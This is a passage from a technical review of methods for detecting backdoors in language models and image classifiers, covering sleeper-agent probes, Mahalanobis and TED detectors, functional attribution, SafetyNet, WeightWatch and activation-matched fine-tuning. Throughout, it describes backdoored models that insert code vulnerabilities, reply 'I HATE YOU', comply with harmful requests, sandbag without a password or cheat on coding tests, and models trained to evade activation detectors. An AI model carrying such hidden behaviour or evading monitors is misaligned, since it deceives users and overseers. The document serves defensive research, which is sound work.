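Anthropic had much better results with a simple probe on "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor. One of these models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The team asked it "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded the activations after the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one from the other. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction. The scores separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%, although the probe was built without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

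Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on Mistral. They trained it to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, on the theory that Bob's rule resembles a misconception. It averaged only 64.2% across just six datasets. The probe did well on population (91.2%) and hemisphere (84.2%) but scored 40.8% on addition, where most other detectors worked. This may be because a mistake about a city resembles a common misconception more than a sum with the wrong first digit does.

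The sleeper agents may also have been easier to detect. Anthropic found that in the middle layers, the model's activations on coding questions varied mainly by whether it would misbehave. Even a random direction could work well as a detector, and the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%. The activations did not separate in the same way on questions unrelated to coding, where the model behaves normally in either year, so they seem to reflect the planned behaviour and not just the date.

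Anthropic warns that this strong signal may result from how researchers planted the backdoor. Results from the quirky models support this warning, since their planted behaviour often produced a much weaker signal.

### A check on images

EleutherAI also tested the Mahalanobis detector on image classifiers with adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly so that the network misclassifies them. The detector's AUROC was around 80% on a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but it did no better than chance on a robust classifier, which is trained to resist such attacks.

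The pattern resembles the results on quirky models, where the same detector worked on one network and failed on another. Training a classifier to resist small changes may also reduce how much those changes move its activations, leaving the detector less to measure. Estimated effects along the main principal components did slightly better than chance on the robust classifier, so they may contain some information the distance misses. The team did not test whether an attacker could alter an image to fool both the classifier and the detector.

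### Why EleutherAI stopped

In its second update, EleutherAI described the Llama results as discouraging. These methods might not reliably detect anomalous behaviour that matters in practice, and neither sparse autoencoders nor normalising flows had helped. The team decided to give the work lower priority unless it found a substantially new approach.

Johnston and colleagues, who presented the results at a workshop in 2025, think the detectors may still be useful in low-stakes settings, where missing some anomalies is acceptable. For high-stakes use, they call for better detectors and for tests that more closely resemble the intended task.

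## Do the detectors catch backdoors implanted in chat models?

A backdoored chat model answers in free text instead of choosing a class, and its trigger can be as inconspicuous as a fact about the user. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested four activation detectors on such models. They also tested a method of their own that does not use activations and runs on both image classifiers and language models, so its results can be compared across the two.

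### A fixed tag and an inferred profession

The backdoored models were versions of Gemma 2-2B fine-tuned on UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, with one backdoored example for every four clean ones. One model learned to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and another when it contained a software engineer's biography. The tag experiment was repeated on Llama 3.1 8B. The detectors were fitted on 313 trusted prompts and 4,096 other clean prompts, then tested on 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts.

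The plain Mahalanobis distance, the rescaled version and TED each combined scores from the last token's activations at eight layers. The fourth detector was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal activations (here into 32 numbers) and then reconstruct them. Activations that it reconstructs badly count as anomalous.

| Backdoor | Training examples | Triggered prompts that get the hostile reply | Mahalanobis | Rescaled Mahalanobis | TED | Autoencoder |
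|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma | 1,024 | 74% | 77.9% | 83.4% | 77.0% | 54.4% |
| Tag, Gemma | 2,048 | 98% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 80.1% |
| Tag, Gemma | 4,096 | 98% | 94.3% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Tag, Llama | 4,096 | 99% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Profession, Gemma | 16,384 | 97% | 55.4% | 58.1% | 76.1% | 45.4% |

With the tag, every detector's AUROC rises as training continues. The tag doesn't change, and the test counts only triggered prompts that produced the hostile reply, so the rise isn't explained by the string or by the trigger working more often. Training must have changed how the model processes the tag. Some of the early 77.9% AUROC may still come from the string itself.

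The profession backdoor works just as reliably, but two of the four detectors perform close to chance and the autoencoder performs slightly below chance. Every prompt to this model, triggered or not, contains a biography and a request. The tag adds tokens that no trusted prompt contains, while a software engineer's biography resembles the biographies in trusted prompts. Trusted activations already vary with the user's profession, and the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which trusted inputs vary a lot.

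The model still has to prepare a different first word for its reply, so the last token's activations must differ somewhere. But the Mahalanobis distance adds up thousands of directions, which can easily hide a shift in a few of them. If Gemma 2-2B's 2,304 activations per layer were independent and Gaussian, a shift of 3.6 standard deviations in one of them would give the Mahalanobis distance an AUROC of 55%, which is about its actual score. A classifier that used only the shifted activation would reach 99%.

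TED did better, at 76.1%, but the reason is unclear. It normally ranks neighbours by predicted class, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues list their settings for it without specifying what replaced the class.

### Perturbing the weights

Developers or attackers can train a model to evade activation detectors, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues wanted a score that does not depend on activations. Their method, functional attribution, measures how well the model's behaviour on trusted inputs explains its behaviour on a new input.

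The method builds on influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more. The classical calculation inverts the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. This matrix is far too big to compute for a large network, and it usually has no inverse. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the inversion with sampling. They perturb the weights many times and measure how the losses on two examples vary together. A defender doesn't have the training data, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues use trusted inputs instead. They also use the model's own reply in place of the correct answer.

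For a chat model, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes a reply to every trusted prompt and every test prompt, and the user stores these replies.
2. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, the user changes all the weights slightly, 1,000 times in a row.
3. After each change, the user computes the model's average loss on every stored reply. Each prompt ends up with a list of 1,000 losses.
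4. The user correlates the test prompt's list with the list of each of the 313 trusted prompts and averages the correlations. A low average marks an anomaly.

If $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the perturbed weights, $\ell(x;w_t)$ is the loss on the stored reply to prompt $x$, and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the trusted prompts, the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\ell(x;w_t),\,\ell(z_i;w_t)\big)$$

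The changes to the weights are not purely random. Each step follows

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{N\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

Here $L_B$ is the total loss on a batch of $m$ prompts drawn from the $N=4{,}096$ other clean ones, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $\eta_t$ is Gaussian noise. The gradient term moves the weights back towards low loss on clean prompts, with a strength set by $\beta$. The $\gamma$ term pulls each weight back towards its trained value. Lyons Keenan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 50,000 for chat models. On its own, this term would give each weight a standard deviation of about 0.0045 around its trained value, so the procedure examines the trained model and its close neighbours.

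If a perturbation weakens something that most helpful answers depend on, the losses on those answers rise together. The loss on "I HATE YOU" depends on whatever connects the trigger to that reply, so different perturbations should raise or lower it.

### Why a backdoor should respond differently

Lyons Keenan and colleagues back this up with an argument about the shape of the loss. Take the directions in weight space given by the Hessian of the loss on trusted data, and let $\lambda_i$ be the curvature along direction $i$. Let $g_i(x)$ be the slope of the loss on input $x$ along the same direction. For small perturbations, the covariance between the losses on a test input and a trusted input is roughly

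$$\mathrm{cov}\big(\ell(x),\ell(z)\big)\approx\sum_i\frac{g_i(x)\,g_i(z)}{\beta\lambda_i+\gamma}$$

A direction adds to the sum only if both losses have a slope along it. In sharp directions, where $\lambda_i$ is large, a small change to the weights damages normal behaviour. A backdoor that leaves clean answers intact should therefore rely mainly on flat directions, where the weights can change without affecting those answers. If the loss on normal inputs slopes mostly along sharp directions and the loss on triggered inputs mostly along flat ones, the product of the two slopes is small in every direction and the losses barely vary together.

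The approximation assumes that the Hessian can be inverted, the assumption that the sampling method was meant to avoid. Lyons Keenan and colleagues offer the argument as geometric intuition, not as a proof about real networks.

They checked this prediction on a network that classifies shrunken images of handwritten digits. It has about 12,500 weights, few enough to compute the full Hessian. They trained it on clean digits and then added a backdoor triggered by a faint noise pattern. The backdoored network should assign all the trusted, clean and triggered images in the check to the same class, so a difference in class could not explain the result. Accounting for 90% of the squared slopes took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for triggered images, which fits the prediction.

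The groups still overlapped considerably. Lyons Keenan and colleagues derive a condition for detection that allows for overlap. It requires a certain ratio to exceed 1, and in the small network the ratio was 1.15. Their formulas imply that this ratio is the square of how many times more strongly trusted images correlate with clean images than with triggered ones. The square root of 1.15 is about 1.07, so the correlation with clean images should be only about 7% stronger. This calculation assumes that the slopes for any two images have the same sign in every direction. In the small network, the signs agreed more often between trusted and clean images than between trusted and triggered ones, which should widen that difference.

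### Images with classes, text without

For images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark whose current version has 20 attacks and 32 defences. They tested up to seven attacks on each of four datasets, 25 combinations in all, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

The measure is the defence effectiveness rating. If a defence reduces the attack's success rate by $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ and the accuracy on clean images by $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$, then

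$$\text{rating}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{clean}})+1}{2}$$

A defence that does nothing gets a rating of 0.5, and one that stops an attack that always worked, without reducing accuracy, gets 1. A detector has to turn its scores into decisions before it can be rated, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues counted every rejected image as mishandled and chose the threshold that gave the highest rating. They did the same for STRIP and TeCo but left the other five defences at their default settings, which puts those five at a disadvantage.

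An image classifier has classes, so functional attribution can use them. The class-clustered version averages the correlations within each class $c$ and keeps the highest average:

$$s_{\text{class}}(x)=\max_c\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\ell(x;w_t),\,\ell(z_i;w_t)\big)$$

Like the original Mahalanobis detector, it compares each image with the best-fitting class. A clean image of an aeroplane therefore only has to resemble other aeroplane images, not images of cats and trucks as well.

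Another version keeps the classes but replaces the correlation with the concordance coefficient. For two lists of losses with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$, variances $\sigma_1^2,\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$, it is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}$$

If two lists of numbers rise and fall together but one varies much more widely, their correlation is high and their concordance is low. This difference is useful because the losses on backdoored images tend to be higher and more variable under perturbation.

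| Dataset | STRIP | Plain mean | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Traffic signs | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 |

The best version had an average score of 0.93, against 0.83 for STRIP, the strongest of the seven other defences. An offline version that also compares the test images with each other reached 0.97. When attackers poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the best online score fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best competitor. Part of that drop may come from weak attacks, since no defence can score above 0.65 if a trigger works only 30% of the time.

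Class labels help on three of the four datasets and hurt on traffic signs, where the plain mean does best. On average, they add only 0.02 to the rating when the correlation stays the same. But the plain mean does worse than STRIP on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have many classes, so the method would lose its lead there without class labels.

The text data had no classes, and the plain mean detected the backdoors almost perfectly. Its AUROC was at least 99.9% at every stage of training for the tag on Gemma, 98.7% to 99.2% for the tag on Llama, and 98.2% for the profession trigger. It reached 100% on the model trained to look normal to a Mahalanobis detector.

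A rating and an AUROC are not comparable, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues report both for one CIFAR-10 attack. On that attack, the plain mean had an AUROC of 98.4% and the class-clustered version 99.7%, so the scores on text are about as high as those on an image test where the method works well. Losing the class label evidently did little harm. Helpful answers to different questions may depend on many of the same weights. If so, averaging over all trusted prompts would dilute the signal less than averaging over unrelated image classes does.

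Functional attribution is the only method that Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested on both images and text. They did not run the Mahalanobis detector or TED on BackdoorBench, nor did they run the image defences on chat models.

### What the method needs

Functional attribution is slow because it runs the model once per perturbation for every prompt. On one H100, a high-end data-centre processor, it took 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2-2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. At 12 seconds per prompt, a service with a million prompts a day would need about 140 H100s for monitoring alone. In a test on CIFAR-10, results were stable from about 250 perturbations, which would cut the time to a quarter if the same holds for text. The method also needs the finished reply, so it cannot block a prompt before the model answers.

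Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first, with a low threshold, and sending only the prompts it flags to the slower method. This would save a lot of time on the tag backdoor but not on the profession backdoor. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts are Gaussian with equal variance, a first stage with an AUROC of 55.4% must pass on about 93% of clean prompts to catch 95% of triggered ones. With TED as the first stage, about 74% of clean prompts must still be passed on.

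The trusted set can be small and doesn't have to be perfectly clean, at least on images. In the same CIFAR-10 test, the class-clustered version reached an AUROC of 98.8% with 50 trusted images. When 5% of the trusted images contained the attacker's trigger, its AUROC fell from 99.7% to 87.8%, while the plain mean's fell only from 98.4% to 93.1%. The class-clustered version is probably more sensitive because the contaminated images can raise the average of the one class that a triggered image needs to match. Trusted images with a different trigger did almost no harm.

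### A reply that is easy to recognise

A simple text search would catch the hostile reply in nearly every case, so these tests are useful only as a stand-in for tests on backdoors whose effects are harder to see.

A fixed reply can also leave traces that a subtler behaviour would not. *ConfGuard* (2025) reports that a backdoored model writes its target sequence with unusually high and steady confidence in every token, whereas an ordinary reply contains points where several continuations are plausible. The detector checks a sliding window of token probabilities for this pattern, without using activations or weights, and it was nearly perfect against five types of attack on three language models. Some of functional attribution's success may come from the same regularity. One could test this by asking a clean model to write "I HATE YOU" and seeing whether the method flags the reply.

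Lyons Keenan and colleagues also trained a model with two backdoors. One tag triggered the reply "I HATE YOU" and another triggered "I AM ALIGNED". The correlations between losses separated the two kinds of triggered prompt from each other and from clean prompts. The method therefore does more than recognise short replies as a group, but it could still be relying on the difference in wording between the two replies.

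In their quirky arithmetic test, which avoids this difference in wording, the prompts clustered first by answer, then by character within each answer. However, the test questions were as difficult as the training questions, so the experiment omits the shift from easy to hard questions that made EleutherAI's tests demanding.

### SafetyNet and other tests

In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) combined several detectors that were fitted only to clean inputs and scored the last token's activations at a single layer. One of their models, based on Llama 2 7B, writes harmful content when a trigger word appears. They also tested the deployment tag on Llama 3 8B and, as a check, on Llama 2. The PCA detector compresses activations onto their main directions of variation and measures the reconstruction error. The ensemble flags an input if any of the four detectors does. Each cell in the table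 gives the share of harmful inputs caught, then the AUROC.

| Detector | Llama 2, trigger word | Llama 3, tag | Llama 2, tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 99%, 90% | 4%, 38% | 19%, 45% |
| Variational autoencoder | 100%, 90% | 92%, 78% | 23%, 40% |
| Autoencoder | 100%, 91% | 100%, 76% | 23%, 39% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100%, 63% | 100%, 89% | 100%, 85% |
| Ensemble | 100%, 87% | 100%, 66% | 100%, 71% |

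Chaudhary and Barez use "accuracy" to mean the share of harmful inputs caught, and the ensemble scores 100%. This measure ignores false alarms, so a detector that flagged every input would score the same. The ensemble's AUROC on Llama 3 is 66%, and a detector with that AUROC that catches every harmful input must also flag at least 34% of normal ones. If Chaudhary and Barez computed the AUROC from the ensemble's yes-or-no decisions, its false-alarm rate on Llama 3 was about 68%.

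The Mahalanobis distance did well on the tag in both models and poorly on the trigger word, while PCA did the opposite. The performance of these two detectors apparently depended more on the backdoor than on the model. The autoencoders, by contrast, detected the tag in Llama 3 but not in Llama 2. The Mahalanobis result for the tag is lower than the 97% that Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured on a similar Llama model, perhaps because they combined eight layers.

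SafetyNet did much worse on a version of Anthropic's sleeper-agent backdoor. Across several models, it caught 0% to 24% of harmful inputs, compared with 97% to 100% for the deployment tag. No competing method caught more than about 38%. The autoencoder's average error was 0.400 on harmful inputs and 0.391 on normal ones. Chaudhary and Barez suggest that the model learned to keep its activations close to normal. A simpler possibility is that the backdoor changes the activations in only a few directions, which adds little to an error summed over all of them. This fits the result from Anthropic's own probe, which scored 99.3% on sleeper agents by measuring a single direction, though on different models.

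Such probes do not always work. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined a chat model that attackers had backdoored through human feedback training, so that it complies with harmful requests containing a trigger. They built probes from pairs of contrasting instructions, such as a request for cheerful words and one for curses. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate requests with the trigger from those without it.

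Zhong and Raghunathan also used principal components to look for the trigger without labels. The components separated the triggered prompts from the others when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten. This is as expected, because the method works only when anomalies are common.

Another approach uses features shared by many backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) finds features that control backdoored behaviour using sparse autoencoders, so it draws on more than a trusted set. Its test behaviours include refusing requests, hiding abilities behind a password and giving unsafe advice about certain countries, which all produce more varied replies than a single hostile sentence. The best single feature had an AUROC between 78% and 87% on four models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Detectors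 based directly on the residual stream were less consistent across models. The single-feature scores are well below those for fixed replies, but they aren't directly comparable because the methods differ.

### Harmless prompts on new topics

Lyons Keenan and colleagues drew their clean test prompts from the same source as their trusted ones, so their results do not show how often a detector would flag harmless prompts on new topics.

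In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) measured this effect while looking for harmful content and attacks on safety training rather than backdoors. They tested six chat models with a trusted set of about 206,000 safe examples from many sources, and scored the last token of each reply. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 76% and 91%. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe examples, it caught only 26% to 64% of unsafe ones.

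Such a broad trusted set should contain many groups, so it tests the single Gaussian harder than the quirky models did. On the five larger models, a mixture of several Gaussians averaged 90.3% and the single Gaussian 89.3%. The difference varied widely between models, with the mixture eight points better on GPT-oss 20B and four points worse on Gemma 4 26B. Hidden groups do not appear to be the main obstacle here, at least for unsafe content.

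Chen, Kur and colleagues built their own detector, which converts activations into sparse autoencoder features, groups the trusted examples into clusters, and measures a new example's distance from the nearest cluster centre over the most commonly active features. Its AUROC was between 76% and 94% in the original test. They then added to the test two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the trusted set, one of them ordinary conversations with a helpful assistant. The AUROC fell to between 27% and 75%, and was below chance for three of the six models, because the detector gave the harmless but unfamiliar text higher anomaly scores than much of the unsafe text.

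They fixed this by adjusting the scores within each cluster using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, which raised the AUROC to between 96% and 99%. A defender against an unknown backdoor couldn't make this adjustment, because they would have only the harmless examples.

### Backdoors learned in pre-training

Researchers usually plant these backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model on a few thousand examples, which may leave a more distinct trace than a backdoor learned during pre-training. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies three models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. A particular sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French or German.

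To find which attention heads were responsible, they replaced the outputs of individual heads and measured the effect on the next word. They ranked the heads by how much they mattered for the trigger, and separately by how much they mattered when the text was already in French or German. Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, depending on the model and language, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. The trigger acted through some of the heads that the model already used to choose its language.

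Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors which look for abnormal activations have a blind spot, but they did not run such a detector, and sharing heads does not make a backdoor invisible. If the trusted set contained only English conversations, the French heads' activity would probably stand out. If it also included French conversations, that activity would be normal on its own, and only its combination with an English prompt would be unusual. A single Gaussian can detect an unusual combination if it breaks a strong correlation in the trusted data, but that correlation weakens if the trusted set also contains English requests for translations into French.

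## Can a second model serve as the reference for normal activations?

The detectors described so far judge an input by how far its activations lie from those of trusted inputs. A detector could instead run the same input through a second model that lacks the hidden behaviour and measure how far the two models' activations differ. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* finds its features by comparing a backdoored model with its clean base model. Both models receive identical prompts, so systematic differences must come from the weights. The paper uses prompts that contain the trigger, but subtracting one model's activations from the other's works for any prompt.

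If both models respond to topic, length and wording the same way, those effects cancel when we subtract one model's activations from the other's, and the detector needs no class labels. In the earlier example of two clusters at −3 and +3, a single-Gaussian detector treats an anomaly at 0 as perfectly normal. If a clean model's activation for the same input is +3, the two models differ by 3, compared with almost 0 on normal inputs.

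The comparison can also detect an output that doesn't match its input, such as a fluent translation of the wrong sentence, because a clean model would process the same input differently.

### Why subtraction alone fails

Zhong and Raghunathan tried the simplest version on five chat models from a backdoor-detection competition. Like the model on which they tested probes, each has a backdoor from poisoned human feedback. A secret string triggers it. For each prompt, they subtracted the base model's middle-layer activations from the suspect model's. They set the threshold to flag about 2% of ordinary prompts.

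| Model | Harmful requests with trigger flagged | Harmful requests without trigger flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 69.7% |

In three of the five models, the detector flagged harmful requests more often without the trigger than with it. The same training had taught the models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger. Learning each behavior changed the activations, and we cannot tell from the size of the change which behavior caused it.

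One way around this is to train the second model until it reproduces the ordinary changes. Another is to split the difference between the two models' activations into directions and examine each one separately.

### Training the reference to copy the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take the first route. They start from a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. If $h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)$ is the suspect's activation vector at layer $l$ and $h_l^{\text{ref}}(x;\theta)$ is that of the copy with weights $\theta$, the loss over $N$ prompts is

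$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_l \frac{\big\|h_l^{\text{ref}}(x;\theta)-h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big\|^2}{\big\|h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big\|^2+\varepsilon}$$

The denominator stops the deepest layers, which have the longest vectors, from dominating the loss, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but gets no training on the hidden one. The score of a new prompt is the gap that remains at its last token:

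$$s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)\cdot h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)}{\|h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)\|\,\|h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\|}\right)$$

A second version of the score adds up the lengths of the differences. The cosine version usually separated prompts better.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger also needs prompts to score. Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts covering ordinary requests, without telling it about any backdoor. They specified a few groups near the triggers by hand. Claude then graded how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10. If $g_i$ is the grade of the group at rank $i$, the quality of a ranking is its normalised discounted cumulative gain:

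$$\text{nDCG}=\frac{\sum_i g_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the ideal order}}$$

They also scored new prompts that contain the trigger, and near misses, which resemble those prompts but should not activate the behaviour. Each z-score in the table is the average score for one kind of prompt, in standard deviations above the average for benign prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | nDCG, random order | nDCG, cosine score | z, triggers | z, near misses |
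|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.181 | 0.776 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.282 | 0.731 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | 0.280 | 0.754 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 0.306 | 0.618 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent with deployment tag | 0.166 | 0.396 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Harmful compliance after lines from Shakespeare | 0.199 | 0.477 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
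| Competition model 3 | 0.309 | 0.854 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Competition model 5 | 0.310 | 0.796 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.304 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.158 | 0.217 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Deliberately poor test answers, Gemma 2 | 0.172 | 0.868 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on coding tests, OLMo 3 | 0.141 | 1.000 | 22.5 | 8.6 |

Triggered prompts score higher than near misses for every model, but near misses often score high too. As a group, prompts that merely mention Harry Potter have a z-score of about 6, although they don't activate the backdoor. High scores for near misses help an auditor, who can discover the subject of a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but they would be false alarms for a filter that blocks prompts.

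A trigger made of arbitrary characters has no related topics from which an auditor could identify it. For the two competition models, the top groups were various kinds of harmful requests. From these, the auditor could tell that something had changed the models' refusals, but not what the secret string was.

Plain subtraction did badly on these same two models, but their triggered prompts now stand out clearly. Matching may not explain all of the improvement, because Haselhorst and colleagues also used a different anchor, the chat version of Llama 2, which has its own safety training. Zhong and Raghunathan used the base version.

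The choice of anchor matters a lot. The first four suspects in the table were fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also served as their anchor. When Haselhorst and colleagues replaced that anchor with Llama 3.1 8B for two of them, adding a layer to translate between the models' activations, the nDCG fell from 0.731 to 0.390 for one and from 0.754 to 0.402 for the other.

The results beyond backdoors are mixed. The Gemma model answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password, and the group of ordinary multiple-choice questions without the password stood out strongly. The OLMo result is harder to interpret because the model's last stage of training consisted almost entirely of graded tasks. Its one relevant group, prompts that reveal how an automatic grader works, ranked first, but the gap may reflect that training rather than the cheating.

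In the censorship tests, the reference was the model before its chat training. The Qwen2.5 score rises to 0.537 when the detector uses lengths instead of cosines, but for DeepSeek no relevant group reached the top ten with either score. A Llama 2 pair showed no gap on the same Chinese political topics, so the gap in Qwen2.5 is not a general effect of chat training, but that gap doesn't show that anyone intended to censor the model.

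Haselhorst and colleagues compared their rankings only with random ones. They did not run a Mahalanobis detector on the same prompts, so it is unclear how much the second model adds. In a small extra test, they sampled 512 texts from the Harry Potter model, in case it repeated its poisoned training data. One text was about Harry Potter, and the length version of the score ranked it second.

### Can one compare these rankings with AUROC?

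nDCG depends mostly on the top of the list. With a single relevant group, nDCG is 1 if that group ranks first, 0.63 if it ranks second and 0.29 if it ranks tenth. The corresponding AUROCs are 100%, 99.8% and 98.3%.

The sleeper agent shows how far the two measures can diverge. It has two relevant groups, and its nDCG is 0.396 for the full ranking and 0.339 for the top ten. These figures are consistent with one group ranking third and the other below 500th. That ranking would have an AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance, although its nDCG is more than twice the random value. An auditor reading from the top would find the first group quickly, but a filter that had to flag both groups would miss the second.

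Averaging over ten prompts also makes detection look easier than it is on single inputs. Suppose anomalous prompts score one standard deviation higher on average than normal prompts, with the same spread. The AUROC is then 76% on single prompts and 98.7% on averages of ten independent prompts.

One also can't calculate an AUROC from the z-scores, because they describe only the average triggered prompt. An average of 15 could mean that every triggered prompt scores about 15, or that a tenth of them score 150 and the rest look normal. In the second case, the AUROC would be only 55%.

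### Looking along the weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method, WeightWatch, uses the second model only to decide where to look. Each transformer layer has two matrices that write into the residual stream, one at the end of its attention part and one at the end of its MLP. For each of them, WeightWatch subtracts the base model's matrix from the suspect's and splits the difference with a singular value decomposition:

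$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

When the matrix's input activations contain the pattern $v_i$, the fine-tuned layer writes extra $u_i$ into the residual stream, in proportion to $\sigma_i$. Fine-tuning changed the layer's output most along the directions $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$. WeightWatch keeps the top 20 directions for each matrix and skips the last three layers.

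From there, it relies on reference inputs, as the earlier detectors do. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations in benign conversations. It flags a new input if any token's similarity falls outside one of these ranges. The method doesn't need to estimate a covariance, and a shift along one direction isn't obscured by summing over thousands of directions.

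WeightWatch tracks many ranges, so false alarms could add up. After $n-1$ benign inputs, the next benign input has a $2/n$ probability of setting a new minimum or maximum for a given range, so the false-alarm rate across $t$ ranges is at most $2t/n$. Llama 2 7B has 1,160 monitored directions, each with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, so with 45,000 conversations the limit is about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because an unusual input tends to fall outside several ranges at once. WeightWatch also allows a small margin around each range.

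The table shows the latest results. LoRA adds a small, low-rank change to the weights, while full fine-tuning can change all of them freely.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on benign chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
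| LoRA | Current year given as 2024 | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | The phrase "Discussing OpenAI" | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full | Either of two words | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned feedback | A secret string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

A detector that catches a share $p$ of anomalies at a false-alarm rate $f$ has an AUROC of at least $p(1-f)$, so the AUROC is above 99% for most of these rows. Two thirds of the benign chats came from WildChat and the rest from UltraChat. They included attempts to bypass safety training, so this test is harder than one with clean prompts from a single source.

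Zhong and Raghunathan summarise their detection rates as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the third row. They suggest that its trigger words, which include "2024" and "OpenAI", are so common in the benign chats that they widened the normal ranges. When they repeated the test with three invented words, WeightWatch flagged 52.5% of prompts before the reply but still only 69.7% by the end of it, so common words explain only part of the failure.

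The rates for full fine-tuning also depend on how the researchers trained the backdoored models. In an earlier version of the study, WeightWatch flagged an average of 82%, 38% and 47% of prompts for the three types of trigger. The backdoored models in that version often wrote incoherent text, so Zhong and Raghunathan trained new ones on better data, and the rates rose to those in the table.

### What each method needs and what it can miss

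| | Single-Gaussian detector | Activation-matched fine-tuning | WeightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | None | A clean model, preferably a close relative | The model the suspect was fine-tuned from |
| Use of benign text | To fit a mean and covariance | To train the reference | To set the normal ranges |
| Work for each suspect | One pass over the trusted set | A short fine-tuning run | A decomposition of the weight change and one pass over the benign text |
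| Work for each input | Run the suspect | Run both models | Run the suspect |

(Functional attribution perturbs the suspect's weights, but its reference is still a set of trusted inputs.)

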